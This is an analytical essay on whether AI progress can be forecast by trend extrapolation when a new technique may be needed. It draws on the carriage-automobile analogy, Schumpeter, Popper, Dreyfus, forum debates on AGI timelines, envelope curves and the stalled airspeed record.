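# Can past progress in AI be extrapolated to date a new technique? The argument from horse carriages and automobiles

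## The question, the analogy and the terms

Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence rest on trend extrapolation. The forecaster takes a quantity such as a test score, assumes that it will keep changing at its past rate, and works out the year in which it will reach a chosen level. Critics object that advanced AI may need a technique nobody has found yet, and that we cannot predict when someone will find it from progress with the old one. They often argue by analogy that coachbuilders would not have arrived at the automobile by improving horse carriages, however long they continued, and that nobody could have predicted when it would arrive from a chart of their progress.

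A sharper version of the comparison appeared in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about AI forecasts. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted that no known way of improving AI systems would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Someone would instead find a different approach at an unknown time, "probably in 2030s, possibly tomorrow (but likely not tomorrow)".

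A reader replied that gradual tweaks might add up to AGI, since evolution produced human intelligence that way. Ruthenis answered that evolution is a poor model for engineering. All organisms share a genetic code, so small edits can lead from one to another through intermediates that survive. Inventors have no such common medium, and nobody reached the airplane by iterating on carriages or the atomic bomb by tinkering with TNT. When others pointed to the many small improvements behind current AI, he said their reasoning would imply that cars came from tinkering with carriages and breeding horses, and refrigerators from tinkering with cold cellars.

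He grants that the car has a lineage, a chain of earlier designs from which engineers developed it step by step. But the horse, until then the best means of personal transport, is not in that chain. The best technology of any moment often came from a series of modest improvements to earlier designs, but those designs need not include whatever was best at the job before. He expects AGI to arrive in the same way, from a line of research now out of favour, as something "continuous-in-retrospect, surprising-in-advance". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, disputes what this implies for forecasts, because he thinks performance can stay near its trend while the lineage changes.

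The idea is much older than the forum. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (English translation 1934), the economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished growth by small adjustments from change that breaks the existing framework. A small shop can become a great department store through innumerable small steps, but a railway does not come about that way. In a footnote, he defined the second kind of change as one whose end state nobody can reach from the old state "by infinitesimal steps". His example was that you can add as many mail coaches as you please, but "you will never get a railway thereby". He also noticed that the owners of stage-coaches do not generally build railways. New methods tend to arrive in new firms that start up beside the old ones, which is a commercial version of Ruthenis's remark about lineage.

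Schumpeter thought the economic theory of his day could study the new equilibrium after such a change but could not foresee it. In *The Creative Response in Economic History*, Schumpeter (1947) went further, arguing that an observer with all the facts can always understand such a response afterwards but practically never beforehand. Both works are about how businesses change. He did not ask whether a trend in travel speeds would have continued through the arrival of the railway, which is a separate question from whether anyone could have foreseen the railway.

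### Discovery, performance and use

The carriage comparison conflates three questions that can have different answers: when someone discovers the technique, when performance reaches a given level, and when the technique is widely used.

Economists have long distinguished some of these. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, recalls Schumpeter's division of technological change into invention (the creation of a new technology), innovation (its commercial introduction) and diffusion (its spread). The gaps can last centuries. Schumpeter remarks that Greek science had probably produced everything needed to build a steam engine, but that this did not help the Greeks or Romans build one. He also notes that Leibniz's suggestion of a Suez Canal had no influence on economic history for two hundred years.

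Those examples also show that "the date of discovery" is ambiguous, since it can mean the date of the idea or of the first working device. Arthur sees invention as a process rather than an event. An inventor links a need to an effect that might satisfy it, and then has to make the parts work, which raises further problems, some of which require their own inventions. If AGI comes from a line of research that is now out of favour, someone may already have had the central idea, and the unknown date would be when someone gets it to work.

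Schumpeter's three phases follow the life of one technology, so they leave out the question about performance. A performance metric, such as travel speed or a test score, measures what people can achieve with the best technique available at the time. Extrapolating the speed of travel, unlike extrapolating the speed of horses, does not assume that people will keep using horses.

A trend may predict when a level of performance will be reached without showing when the technique behind it is discovered. Suppose the fastest ferry across a strait took 16 hours in 1800, 8 hours in 1825 and 4 hours in 1850. The time halves every 25 years, so a forecaster in 1850 predicts 2 hours for 1875. Two different histories could fit these figures. In one, an engineer builds the first steamboat in 1805, but it is slower than the sailing ships, and only an improved model takes the record in 1840. In the other,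 nobody builds a steamboat until 1838, and it takes the record two years later. The list of record crossings is the same in both. The forecaster may well be right about 1875, but could not work out from that list when the first steamboat was built, even in hindsight.

The forecast for 1875 could also fail. If sail had reached its limit and nobody had found a successor, crossing times would have stopped falling. So the trend gives a date for a level of performance only if improvements, of whatever kind, keep coming at the old rate. A 2-hour record wouldn't show when steam was in wide use either, since most passengers might still be crossing by sail because it was cheaper.

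Trends tend to look smoother when the metric covers more. Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, observes that technology's contribution to economy-wide growth is fairly stable, while a single sector may change little for decades or even centuries and then change sharply, sometimes without much warning. A forecaster who extrapolates an average over many tasks may therefore see steady progress even when performance on one task jumps.

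### The AI systems in question

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical weights, also called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, one fragment at a time, and then to follow instructions and do tasks. ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

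LLMs use the transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017. For language, researchers had previously used recurrent networks, which processed a text in order and compressed it into a memory of fixed size. A transformer keeps the earlier text available and computes which other parts of the text are relevant to each position. It can also process many positions at once during training, which makes very large training runs practical.

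Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, more data and more parameters with broadly the same method. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as these inputs grow, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Ruthenis accepts the laws but objects that they concern perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the text it has to predict. He argues that perplexity is not the same as general intelligence or usefulness. People can therefore accept the trend and still disagree about which performance metric to extrapolate.

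AGI has no agreed definition, so two forecasters can expect the same systems in the same years and still give different dates for AGI. Ruthenis tells readers who would already call current models AGI to substitute "autonomous AI", "transformative AI" or "innovative AI".

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmark discoveries on the way to current LLMs. In order, with a short explanation of each, they are:

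- 1950s: neural networks.
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with further layers of units between its input and its output.
- 2010: modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers on large amounts of data.
- 2017: the transformer, and with it the LLM.
- 2022: training on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Alexander pairs this step with the appearance of chatbots.
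- 2024: reasoning at length before answering. The model writes out intermediate steps and so spends more computing power on each question. The usual names are "chain of thought" and "test-time compute".

Someone else could draw up the list differently. They might include translation by neural networks, which overtook elaborate hand-designed systems from 2014. The list also mixes dates of discovery with dates of use. Researchers were already prompting models to write out their reasoning in 2022, two years before the date listed for it. For the transformer, Alexander counts five years from its invention to ChatGPT, which he calls its first commercial success, and thinks that developers spent most of that time scaling up.

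### S-curves

Critics of extrapolation often say that growth of this kind must follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as a technique nears its limit. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, finds the slogan "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" annoying in debates about AI, but concedes that it is technically true, since no process can keep growing for ever.

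The difficulty is in knowing when. The standard formula for an S-curve is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where y is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and m is the midpoint, the moment at which performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost exactly the exponential L·e^(k(t − m)). Now double the ceiling and move the midpoint later by one doubling time, which is (ln 2)/k. The early part of the curve does not change. A forecaster who has only early data can therefore measure how fast performance is growing and cannot tell a low ceiling from a high one.

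The formula describes a single technique. A successor has its own S-curve with a different ceiling, and it may start well below the level the old technique has reached, as the steamboat of 1805 did in the example. Evidence that LLM progress is flattening would therefore bear on how far scaling can go, but much less directly on what AI systems of any kind will achieve by a given year.

### What counts as a new technique

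In this report, a new technique is a method that differs in kind from the one in use and that nobody reaches by improving the old one step by step. Writers on AI usually call this a "new paradigm". The hard part of the definition is deciding what counts as a difference in kind.

Arthur offers the most careful test of whether a technology is radically novel. Every technology, he argues, rests on a base principle, the idea of using some effect for a purpose. The principle of a clock, for example, is to count the beats of something that oscillates steadily. A technology is radically novel if it achieves its purpose through a principle new to that purpose. Radar qualifies because it detected approaching aircraft by the echoes of radio pulses, whereas people in the 1930s had listened for them. The turbojet qualifies because it replaced the piston engine and propeller with the thrust of a gas turbine.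 Arthur counts Watt's steam engine as an improvement on Newcomen's, because it added a separate condenser but kept the same principle. He notes that an improvement can matter more economically than a pure invention, so a technology's importance doesn't show whether it is radically novel. The motor car passes the test easily because it used burning fuel in place of an animal's muscles.

Arthur admits grey areas, and AI seems to fall into one. On his account, the components of a technology are also technologies, each with its own base principle, so a technology can have a radically new part without being radically new itself. The transformer, introduced in 2017, gave neural networks direct access to earlier text in place of a running memory, which looks like a new principle for using that text. But as a way to get a machine to handle language, it is still a neural network whose weights a training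 procedure adjusts on examples, and that principle was not new. Both descriptions are accurate, and a forecaster's choice between them will affect how many new techniques they count in the history of AI.

Alexander treats newness as a matter of degree and asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and today's LLMs will be. On his reading of the sceptics, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may be deep learning systems but not LLMs, while Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else, which would make the common ancestor older.

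A technique's ancestry also need not determine how much it changes the world. The new approach that Ruthenis predicts might be a completely novel neurosymbolic design, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, or "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". He expects either one to change the world within a year. But the tweak would descend directly from today's best systems, and in that case the automobile is the wrong comparison.

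## The case that the discovery of a new technique cannot be dated

If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, anyone who predicts a year for AGI is also predicting a year for the idea. Some philosophers think predicting the idea's year is logically impossible. Thane Ruthenis bases a similar view on how inventors search, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus bases his on how little we can learn about a distant goal from early success. Each argument could fail without weakening the others.

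### Predicting an idea and having it

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, published the best-known version of this argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He claimed to refute the belief that history follows laws of development from which we can predict its next stage. As quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict the course of history.

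Popper found the premise about knowledge convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger illustrates it with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

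In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He remarks that people in 1900 had not conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they did not even consider them unlikely. He distrusts probabilities for such developments as much as he distrusts dates.

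Applied to techniques, the argument in its strongest form is:

1. To predict a new technique in detail, a forecaster must describe how it works.
2. Anyone who can describe how it works already has the idea.
3. So nobody can predict in detail a technique that nobody has thought of.
4. A forecaster who doesn't know how the technique works cannot tell how much work remains before someone finds it.
5. So nobody can date its discovery.

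The first three steps are hard to deny, but they may be true only by definition. *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay on Mises Wire, compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's logic likewise doesn't show that the future holds any knowledge we lack. The essayist thinks it probably does, but bases this on the evidence of the past. Logic also cannot show that AGI needs an idea nobody has had, and people who expect scaling to be enough deny that it does.

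Suppose AGI does need a new technique. The essay also mentions, without relying on it, that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television although they did not know how to make a set. They could do this because they described television by what it would do. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have done the same. If he had predicted that within ten years someone would find a way for one person to move a load that then took ten people, he would not have invented anything, and his prediction could have been right or wrong.

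Deutsch's examples are harder to treat in this way, since hardly anyone in 1900 was asking for an internet. AGI is more like television. People define AGI by what it will do and have discussed it for decades without knowing how to build it. So a forecaster can at least specify the event they are trying to date.

The step from 4 to 5 is weaker. Step 4 is right about one way of setting a date, which is to list the remaining jobs and add up the months. An engineer with the plans for a bridge can do this, but nobody can do it for an invention without a plan. People also date events they don't understand by looking at how often similar events have happened. A patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year without knowing what any of them will contain. That estimate is a prediction about the growth of knowledge, and the office doesn't have to invent anything to make it.

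The patent office is predicting a total over thousands of inventions, though, which is much easier than predicting the date of any one of them. Someone who expects AGI to come from one decisive technique can't rely on such a total. They may be able to estimate the chance of discovering the technique in a given year, but that would leave a wide range of possible dates.

In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a website about thinking and decisions, Popper argues that we cannot foresee the future of a unique process by observing it, and that the most careful study of one caterpillar will not help us predict that it will become a butterfly. He is right about someone who has seen only one caterpillar, but someone who has watched a hundred can say roughly when the next one will pupate, even without knowing how the change works. How far his argument applies to AGI therefore depends on whether its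 arrival is a unique event or one more case of a new technique replacing an old one.

Popper also has a formal argument, published in full only in 1982, meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He extends it to a whole society of predictors, so it is meant to hold even when the forecaster and the inventor are different people, as they usually are. But this argument too is about predicting the content of results rather than their timing. You can estimate when a colleague will finish a calculation from how long such calculations usually take, even though you can't know the result until the calculation is done.

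In his preface, Popper rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Admirers have credited him with more than this. The publisher, Routledge, advertises the book with the journalist Samuel Brittan's remark that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

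Popper's argument permits some trend extrapolation in AI and rules out the rest. He would accept the conditional prediction "If test scores keep rising at the present rate, they will reach 90% in 2028". He would not accept an unconditional prediction that they will reach 90% in 2028, because whether they keep rising depends on what researchers discover. This caution is reasonable, since a past trend need not continue. But it is a doubt about how reliable trends are, and we can only settle it by looking at how past trends have fared.

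### Searching by small steps and by new combinations

When Ruthenis told readers of *A Bear Case* that evolution is a poor model for engineering, he made the same point about gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a neural network, which also gets a long way by small steps. In full, his argument is:

1. A search can get from one design to a very different one by small improvements only if every design is a setting of some common medium, and a path of useful intermediate designs connects them.
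2. Evolution has such a medium in the genome, and gradient descent has one in the network's parameters.
3. Inventors have no such medium. They make new technologies by combining ideas from separate lineages.
4. So the successor to the leading technique will usually come from outside the leading technique's lineage.
5. So progress on the leading technique says little about when its successor will arrive.

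Ruthenis later withdrew the first half of step 3. He decided that technology does have a common medium, something like the space of all ideas a human mind can conceive. He kept the claim about lineage, which he supports with the history of cars and refrigerators. Thomas Kwa, his main opponent in the exchange, accepted that new technologies often replace ones with a different lineage.

The withdrawal damages the argument less than it might seem to. A space of conceivable ideas may connect horse breeding to the internal combustion engine, but no horse breeder would have found a useful improvement at every step between them. Ruthenis needs to show only that inventors tend to reach the next leading technique from somewhere other than the current one. He can support this with historical evidence, without a theory of the space of ideas.

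That history is less clear for AI than for cars. His example of a leap in AI was the step from fully connected networks, a simple early design in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, to the transformer. Other readers replied that several inventions came in between. Three years before the transformer, researchers had introduced attention, the mechanism by which a transformer finds the relevant parts of a text, and it had already greatly improved machine translation. The transformer's designers dropped the recurrent part of the older networks, kept attention and added several other ideas. Someone who followed the best translation systems of 2016 would therefore have seen the main ingredient of the next technique, though they might not have known to single it out. Kwa concluded that the largest single step anyone could claim was from the best recurrent networks to the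 transformer.

The argument has a more basic problem when it is used against LLMs. By Ruthenis's own account, gradient descent can take a network by small steps to programs of a completely different kind, provided that the network's design can run them. So even if inventors never reach AGI by improving LLMs, a training run might produce it inside an LLM without anyone inventing a new design. To rule this out, Ruthenis needs a separate claim about what training can find. He argues in the post that LLMs solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, along with close neighbours of those problems, and generalise much less than people think. Experiments on LLMs can test that claim, but the difference between evolution and invention does not support it.

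Step 5 also doesn't follow from step 4 without further assumptions. Work on the leading technique can speed up work on its rivals, because it pays for computers, software and trained people that the rivals can use. One reader also questioned the contrast with evolution, since a molecule either replicates or doesn't, and evolution succeeds by making a vast number of attempts. The reader suggested that if tens of thousands of developers each try hundreds of small alternatives, a few of them might find the next transformer. The number of people searching would then give some indication of when they will find it, even if nobody could say which alternative would succeed.

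Ruthenis rejects inferring the date from the progress of LLMs, but he still estimates it. Though he says that he does not know the timings, he thinks that few major insights remain to be found and guesses that finding them will take 5 to 15 years. He wrote this in March 2025, so his guess implies roughly 2030 to 2040. He bases it on his own understanding of what LLMs lack, and he told Kwa that he prefers such direct reasoning to comparisons with similar cases.

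### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, when its leaders were predicting human-level machines within a generation on the strength of programs that worked in small artificial settings. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he describes the mistake that he thinks they made. They assumed that their first programs lay on a continuum with full intelligence at the far end, so that any improvement counted as progress towards it. He credits the idea of a "first step" fallacy to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who came to doubt that the field would reach its goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the researchers' claim to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. As an argument about dates, it goes:

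1. Progress with a method brings a goal closer only if the method, taken further, would reach that goal.
2. Early progress can look the same whether or not the method would reach it.
3. So early progress does not show that the method will reach the goal, or when.
4. If it will not, the goal has to wait for another method, and progress with the first gives no date for that.

Step 2 is not always true. A monkey can see the top of the tree, and in many fields engineers can calculate a method's limit long before they reach it. Nobody has a comparable calculation for neural networks. Scaling laws describe how well a larger model will predict text, but they don't identify a point at which the model becomes generally intelligent.

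Tests that only a generally intelligent system could pass would distinguish the two cases, but researchers have often chosen such tests badly. A reader of *A Bear Case* recalls that Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level, and machines then managed it without. Cases like this support Dreyfus, because each achievement looked like a large step towards general intelligence only until a machine managed it. Still, the fact that machines fail fewer and fewer of these tests is some evidence of progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus was writing about programs that could do one thing in one setting. The more kinds of task a single system can do, the harder it is to argue that its successes have nothing to do with generality.

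Even where the fallacy applies, we can't infer from it how far away the goal is. Someone who climbed a tree in 1960 made no progress towards the moon, yet the first landing was nine years away because other people were building rockets. Dreyfus's argument is a reason to ignore the tree-climber's progress when we estimate the date of the landing, but not a reason to expect a late one.

### From "cannot be dated" to "not soon"

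People often draw the further conclusion anyway. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post of 16 October on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. Bouchard means a demanding kind of AGI, one that matches people in learning from few examples, reliability, handling novel problems and producing original ideas. Most of the post argues from the weaknesses of LLMs in 2025 that they will not become AGI. Near the end, Bouchard grants that some better technique will come eventually, but says that there is "no telling how long it will take to be discovered", and that even if it were discovered soon, it would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to working AGI within seven years. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, posted that November, Bouchard still put the chance of AGI before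 the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that LLMs will not lead to AGI and objected only to the remark about seven years. He asked Bouchard to imagine being told in 2018 about a kind of AI that amounted to a paper or two and that almost nobody took seriously. Within seven years, people would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and write 40,000 papers about it. The best AI of 2018 could not pass a science test for 13-year-olds, but this new kind would pass doctoral qualifying exams in every field and solve unseen problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes thought Bouchard would have called this "extremely unlikely" in 2018, yet it had happened. He added that the next technique might develop faster, because researchers now have far more computing power and better software.

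Bouchard was not persuaded, because LLMs had made a lot of progress in seven years but had not become AGI, so they did not show that a technique could do so in that time. Even people who think LLMs will become AGI mostly expect it to take two to seven more years, for a total of 9 to 14. Bouchard also doubted that software written for deep learning would help much with a technique outside it, and another reader expected a different technique to run into its own bottlenecks. Byrnes replied that only some of the software would carry over, but that this part would let future researchers work faster.

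Byrnes also accused Bouchard of defending a weaker claim than the one in the post. It is easy to argue that a new technique might well take more than seven years, but the post needed to show that it would almost certainly take more, and Byrnes saw no argument for that. Bouchard answered that the confidence came from "an intuition from observing progress in AI", and offered other comparisons. Backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight in a network, dates from 1970 on Bouchard's account, and the first great success of deep learning in image recognition came 41 years later. The first mathematical model of a neural network came in 1943, and a victory over one of the world's best Go players came 73 years later, in 2016.

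Bouchard then turned to two eminent researchers who each published a plan for AGI in 2022. Yann LeCun said in 2024 that his would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Richard Sutton gave a 25% chance of "understanding intelligence" by 2030. Bouchard took both as hopes rather than forecasts. LeCun's estimate favours a long wait, but Sutton's is hard to reconcile with the post. It isn't clear whether Sutton meant understanding intelligence well enough to build it. If he did, his figure is 250 times Bouchard's ceiling, and the two are compatible only if Sutton was wildly overconfident.

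Byrnes had a better objection than the story about 2018. He said the seven years need not start now, since people nobody has heard of may already have the right idea, and it may be ten years old. He agreed that a line of research takes much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to AGI. But the period that matters starts with its last obscure paper, after which its results are too impressive to ignore, and that period could be short. He also recalled that Wilbur Wright once thought flight was 50 years away and was flying two years later. Bouchard replied "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" to the idea that someone may already have found the technique.

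That reply is reasonable but incompatible with the figure of 0.1%. Let p be the chance that someone has already conceived the right technique, and q the chance that, if so, it will lead to working AGI within seven years. The chance of AGI within seven years is at least p × q, since other routes can only add to it, so p × q must be below 0.1% if the total is. Byrnes said that he would not have objected to a value of q under 20%. But if q is 20%, p has to be below 0.5%, so Bouchard would have to be more than 99.5% sure that nobody has had the idea yet. Someone who calls p "basically unknowable", as Bouchard does, cannot be that sure. A tiny q would also keep the total below 0.1%, but Bouchard declined to give a number for q.

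One way out would be to give no probabilities. Bouchard had come close to this earlier in the exchange, when he cited Deutsch's point that to predict new science is to create it, and doubted that anyone can say what new science is likely. On that view, a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2032 is as empty as a forecast that it almost certainly will not. Deutsch himself uses the argument largely against pessimists. He recalls a warning from around 1970 that colour television had no long-term future, because the red in its screens depended on europium, a scarce element. Manufacturers later switched to another kind of screen that did not need it. The people who gave the warning had mistakenly assumed that a solution they could not foresee would not come.

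Being unable to date a new technique is no reason to think it is far off. If we had no information about when it will arrive, we would have no reason to favour the distant future over the next few years. Nor would our ignorance make AGI within seven years likely, or support putting the chance at 50%. A low probability may still be right, but it needs evidence that such techniques are rare or slow to develop. Bouchard's 41 and 73 years are evidence of that kind, as are Byrnes's seven. But using them means estimating the date from how long earlier techniques took, which contradicts the claim that the date cannot be estimated.

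## The case that performance trends continue through changes of technique

Even if nobody can predict when the next technique will arrive, a forecaster can still extrapolate performance. To predict how well people will be able to do something in 20 years, the forecaster extends the trend in the best performance so far, without specifying the technique they will use. In AI, this means extrapolating a test score, or the computing power available for training, without assuming that the system that reaches a given level will be an LLM.

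People who hold this view need to explain why progress would continue at the same rate when one technique replaces another. They also need to account for trends that continued smoothly through several techniques and then stopped.

### Envelope curves

Technology forecasters turned the idea into a method in the 1960s, and Robert Ayres, a physicist who moved into economics, became one of its main defenders. Hetman explains the procedure in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 survey for a NATO research group. The forecaster draws the S-curve of each technique that has served a given purpose, then draws the envelope curve, a line connecting the tops of these curves. Many published envelopes look straight on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The best performance had therefore grown exponentially, although no single technique did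 so for long.

Hetman saw the method's main advantage as avoiding the ceiling that limits any forecast about one technique. Forecasters could use it to anticipate replacements that were still unknown. It assumes that technological development has a kind of inertia, and that each new system takes over before engineers have exhausted the old one. Ayres (2006), in *Turning point*, recalls making a similar argument that the economy's inertia makes the future more likely to continue past trends than to depart from them. But "inertia" only names the regularity and doesn't identify what causes it.

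Hetman himself expected the envelope to flatten into an S-curve eventually, and he noticed that the literature had repeated the same examples for a decade.

The best-known example today is computing. In Edge's *The Singularity*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that computers had grown exponentially through five techniques: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then changed to transistors, which work in a completely different way. Kurzweil charted 49 famous computers, beginning with the machines that processed the 1890 American census, and found that the growth continued through all five techniques. He expected chips to reach their limit in about 12 years and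 three-dimensional circuits to replace them as the sixth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) based a general view of the future on exponential trends.

Computing is a favourable case. All five techniques did the same job, so buyers could compare them directly on speed and price. The four changeovers also all happened in one industry, which people study because it grew so quickly.

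### Three techniques and one trend

A calculation shows when an envelope looks exponential. It uses three techniques that follow the standard S-curve formula, each with a growth speed (k) of 0.2 a year. Their ceilings (L) are 10, 100 and 1,000, and they reach half of those ceilings in years (m) 10, 30 and 50. People adopt each technique when it overtakes the one before. The last column shows an exponential that starts at 1.3 and grows tenfold every 20 years.

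| Year | First technique | Second technique | Third technique | Best available | Steady exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | under 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 12 | 2.5 | 12 | 13 |
| 30 | 9.8 | 50 | 18 | 50 | 41 |
| 40 | 10 | 88 | 119 | 119 | 130 |
| 50 | 10 | 98 | 500 | 500 | 411 |
| 60 | 10 | 100 | 881 | 881 | 1,300 |

The second technique overtakes the first in year 18, and the third overtakes the second in year 38. For the first 58 years, the best available performance stays within 25% of the steady exponential, even as it rises several hundredfold. After that the third technique flattens, and only a fourth could keep performance near the exponential.

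Without the third technique, the best available performance is 88 in year 40, 98 in year 50 and 100 in year 60, but the record of best performances is the same until year 38. A forecaster in year 35 sees a best performance of 73, exactly on the line, and predicts 411 for year 50. The true figure will be 500 if the third technique exists and 98 if it doesn't, and the forecaster can't tell which from the record. A survey of rival techniques would help, because by year 35 the third technique already performs at 47, about two-thirds of the best technique's level.

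Suppose instead that the third technique comes ten years later, so that it takes over in year 49. Performance stays just below 100 for most of a decade, then climbs quickly again. The renewed growth doesn't make up for the lost time, and performance reaches 411 in year 58, eight years after the forecast date.

The near-exponential growth comes from the numbers chosen, with each ceiling ten times the last and a new technique every 20 years. Irregular ceilings or gaps would make the envelope crooked. So a forecaster who extends an envelope has to assume that successors will keep arriving at roughly the old rate and with roughly the old advantage. That is still a prediction about discovery, but a much weaker one than a date for a particular discovery, which the forecaster doesn't need.

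### Why the rate might hold

One reason to expect continuity is that people adopt a new technique when it becomes slightly better than the old one. Early versions usually work badly, and few users will accept something worse. The changeover therefore happens when the two techniques perform about equally well, so the best available performance doesn't jump. In the example, the third technique undergoes almost four decades of development before it affects the record.

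This explains why there might be no jump, but not why there would be no stall, since two curves can cross only if a second technique exists. It also assumes that a half-developed technique does the job to some degree. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) gives a case with a threshold. To turn pig iron into steel in bulk, a furnace has to reach about 1,540°C. Raising the temperature from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was worth little, but raising it from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth an enormous amount because it made large-scale steelmaking possible. A further 50 degrees would have been worth much less. A forecaster could therefore have had a smooth trend in furnace temperature and still not have foreseen the growth of the steel industry.

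Thomas Kwa argued against Thane Ruthenis that performance trends continue because many small improvements add up. Suppose researchers double a system's performance each year through 14 separate improvements of about 5% each. If one of them gives 20% instead, performance rises 2.3-fold that year, and if one fails, it rises 1.9-fold. The total hardly depends on any single improvement, so nobody needs to predict each one. This averaging also works across a change of technique if the new technique arrives in pieces. For example, translation systems used attention three years before the transformer. Averaging fails if most of the gain comes from one idea, and Ruthenis thinks AGI will need such an idea.

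In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that new paradigms have helped in the past by letting scaling continue after the old one stopped turning more computing power into better results. He thinks AI companies don't need a new paradigm while LLMs still benefit from scale, and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try out proposals they already have, until one works and progress resumes from where it stopped, at the same rate. He concludes that extending the current trend is the best way to forecast AI, and that it may work even if LLMs never become AGI.

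The history of invention gives this case some support. Alexander Graham Bell in Boston and Elisha Gray in Chicago filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Henry Bessemer in England and William Kelly in America found the same way to heat iron at about the same time. Ayres infers from such coincidences that many people see the same opportunity and pursue it in parallel. If LLMs stalled, everyone in a very rich industry would have a reason to look for another technique.

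Ayres also shows how long a well-motivated search can take. Seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, knew that accurate navigation needed a clock that would keep time on a moving ship. The solution used a spring, but good spring steel was hard to make until the 1740s. Physicists who had seen the hydrogen bomb quickly follow the atomic bomb expected controlled fusion to be manageable too, but then discovered unexpected instabilities in the hot gas. In his view, the chance of a major innovation depends very heavily on the state of its supporting technologies, so money and effort cannot produce one on demand.

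Alexander's "few months" therefore depends on whether someone has already proposed a workable alternative, and he gives no evidence that anyone has. His account also makes this harder to believe, because if AI companies avoid new paradigms while LLMs are profitable, nobody will have tested the existing proposals on a large scale, and some may have problems that appear only at that scale. He has a better argument about what happens once someone finds the right technique. The companies will already own the data centres, so they could scale it up much faster than they scaled the transformer.

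### The airspeed record

Aircraft speed is a difficult case for the view that performance trends continue through changes of technique, and Alexander describes it himself in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, as engineers improved each one until it neared its limit and then replaced it with a better one. The last generation, which he identifies as ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor, and the record still stands.

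That record dates from 1976. Hetman's survey appeared the next year, with a chart that followed the speed of travel from trains and cars through aircraft to chemical rockets, and then continued to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft. Another chart extended the speed of American combat aircraft both as an exponential and as an S-curve. Even the S-curve had its ceiling at orbital velocity, 17,400 miles an hour, which is eight times the 1976 record that still stands.

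Alexander thinks that people could have foreseen that flight speeds would stop rising. A good engineer could have worked out the limit of a ramjet, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for whatever came next. Ayres describes some of the evidence they would have had. People had assumed that flight speeds would rise more or less smoothly with engine power, but near the speed of sound, turbulence and the power an aircraft needs both increase sharply. Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as slower airliners and lost money despite large subsidies.

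This is a good reply, and it implies that a forecaster should extend a trend only after checking whether anyone can build the next technique and whether anyone will pay for it. But it's easier to pick out the decisive engineering and economic facts in hindsight. The people who drew the charts in Hetman's survey worked when plenty of engineers and economists knew about aircraft, and they still extended the trend.

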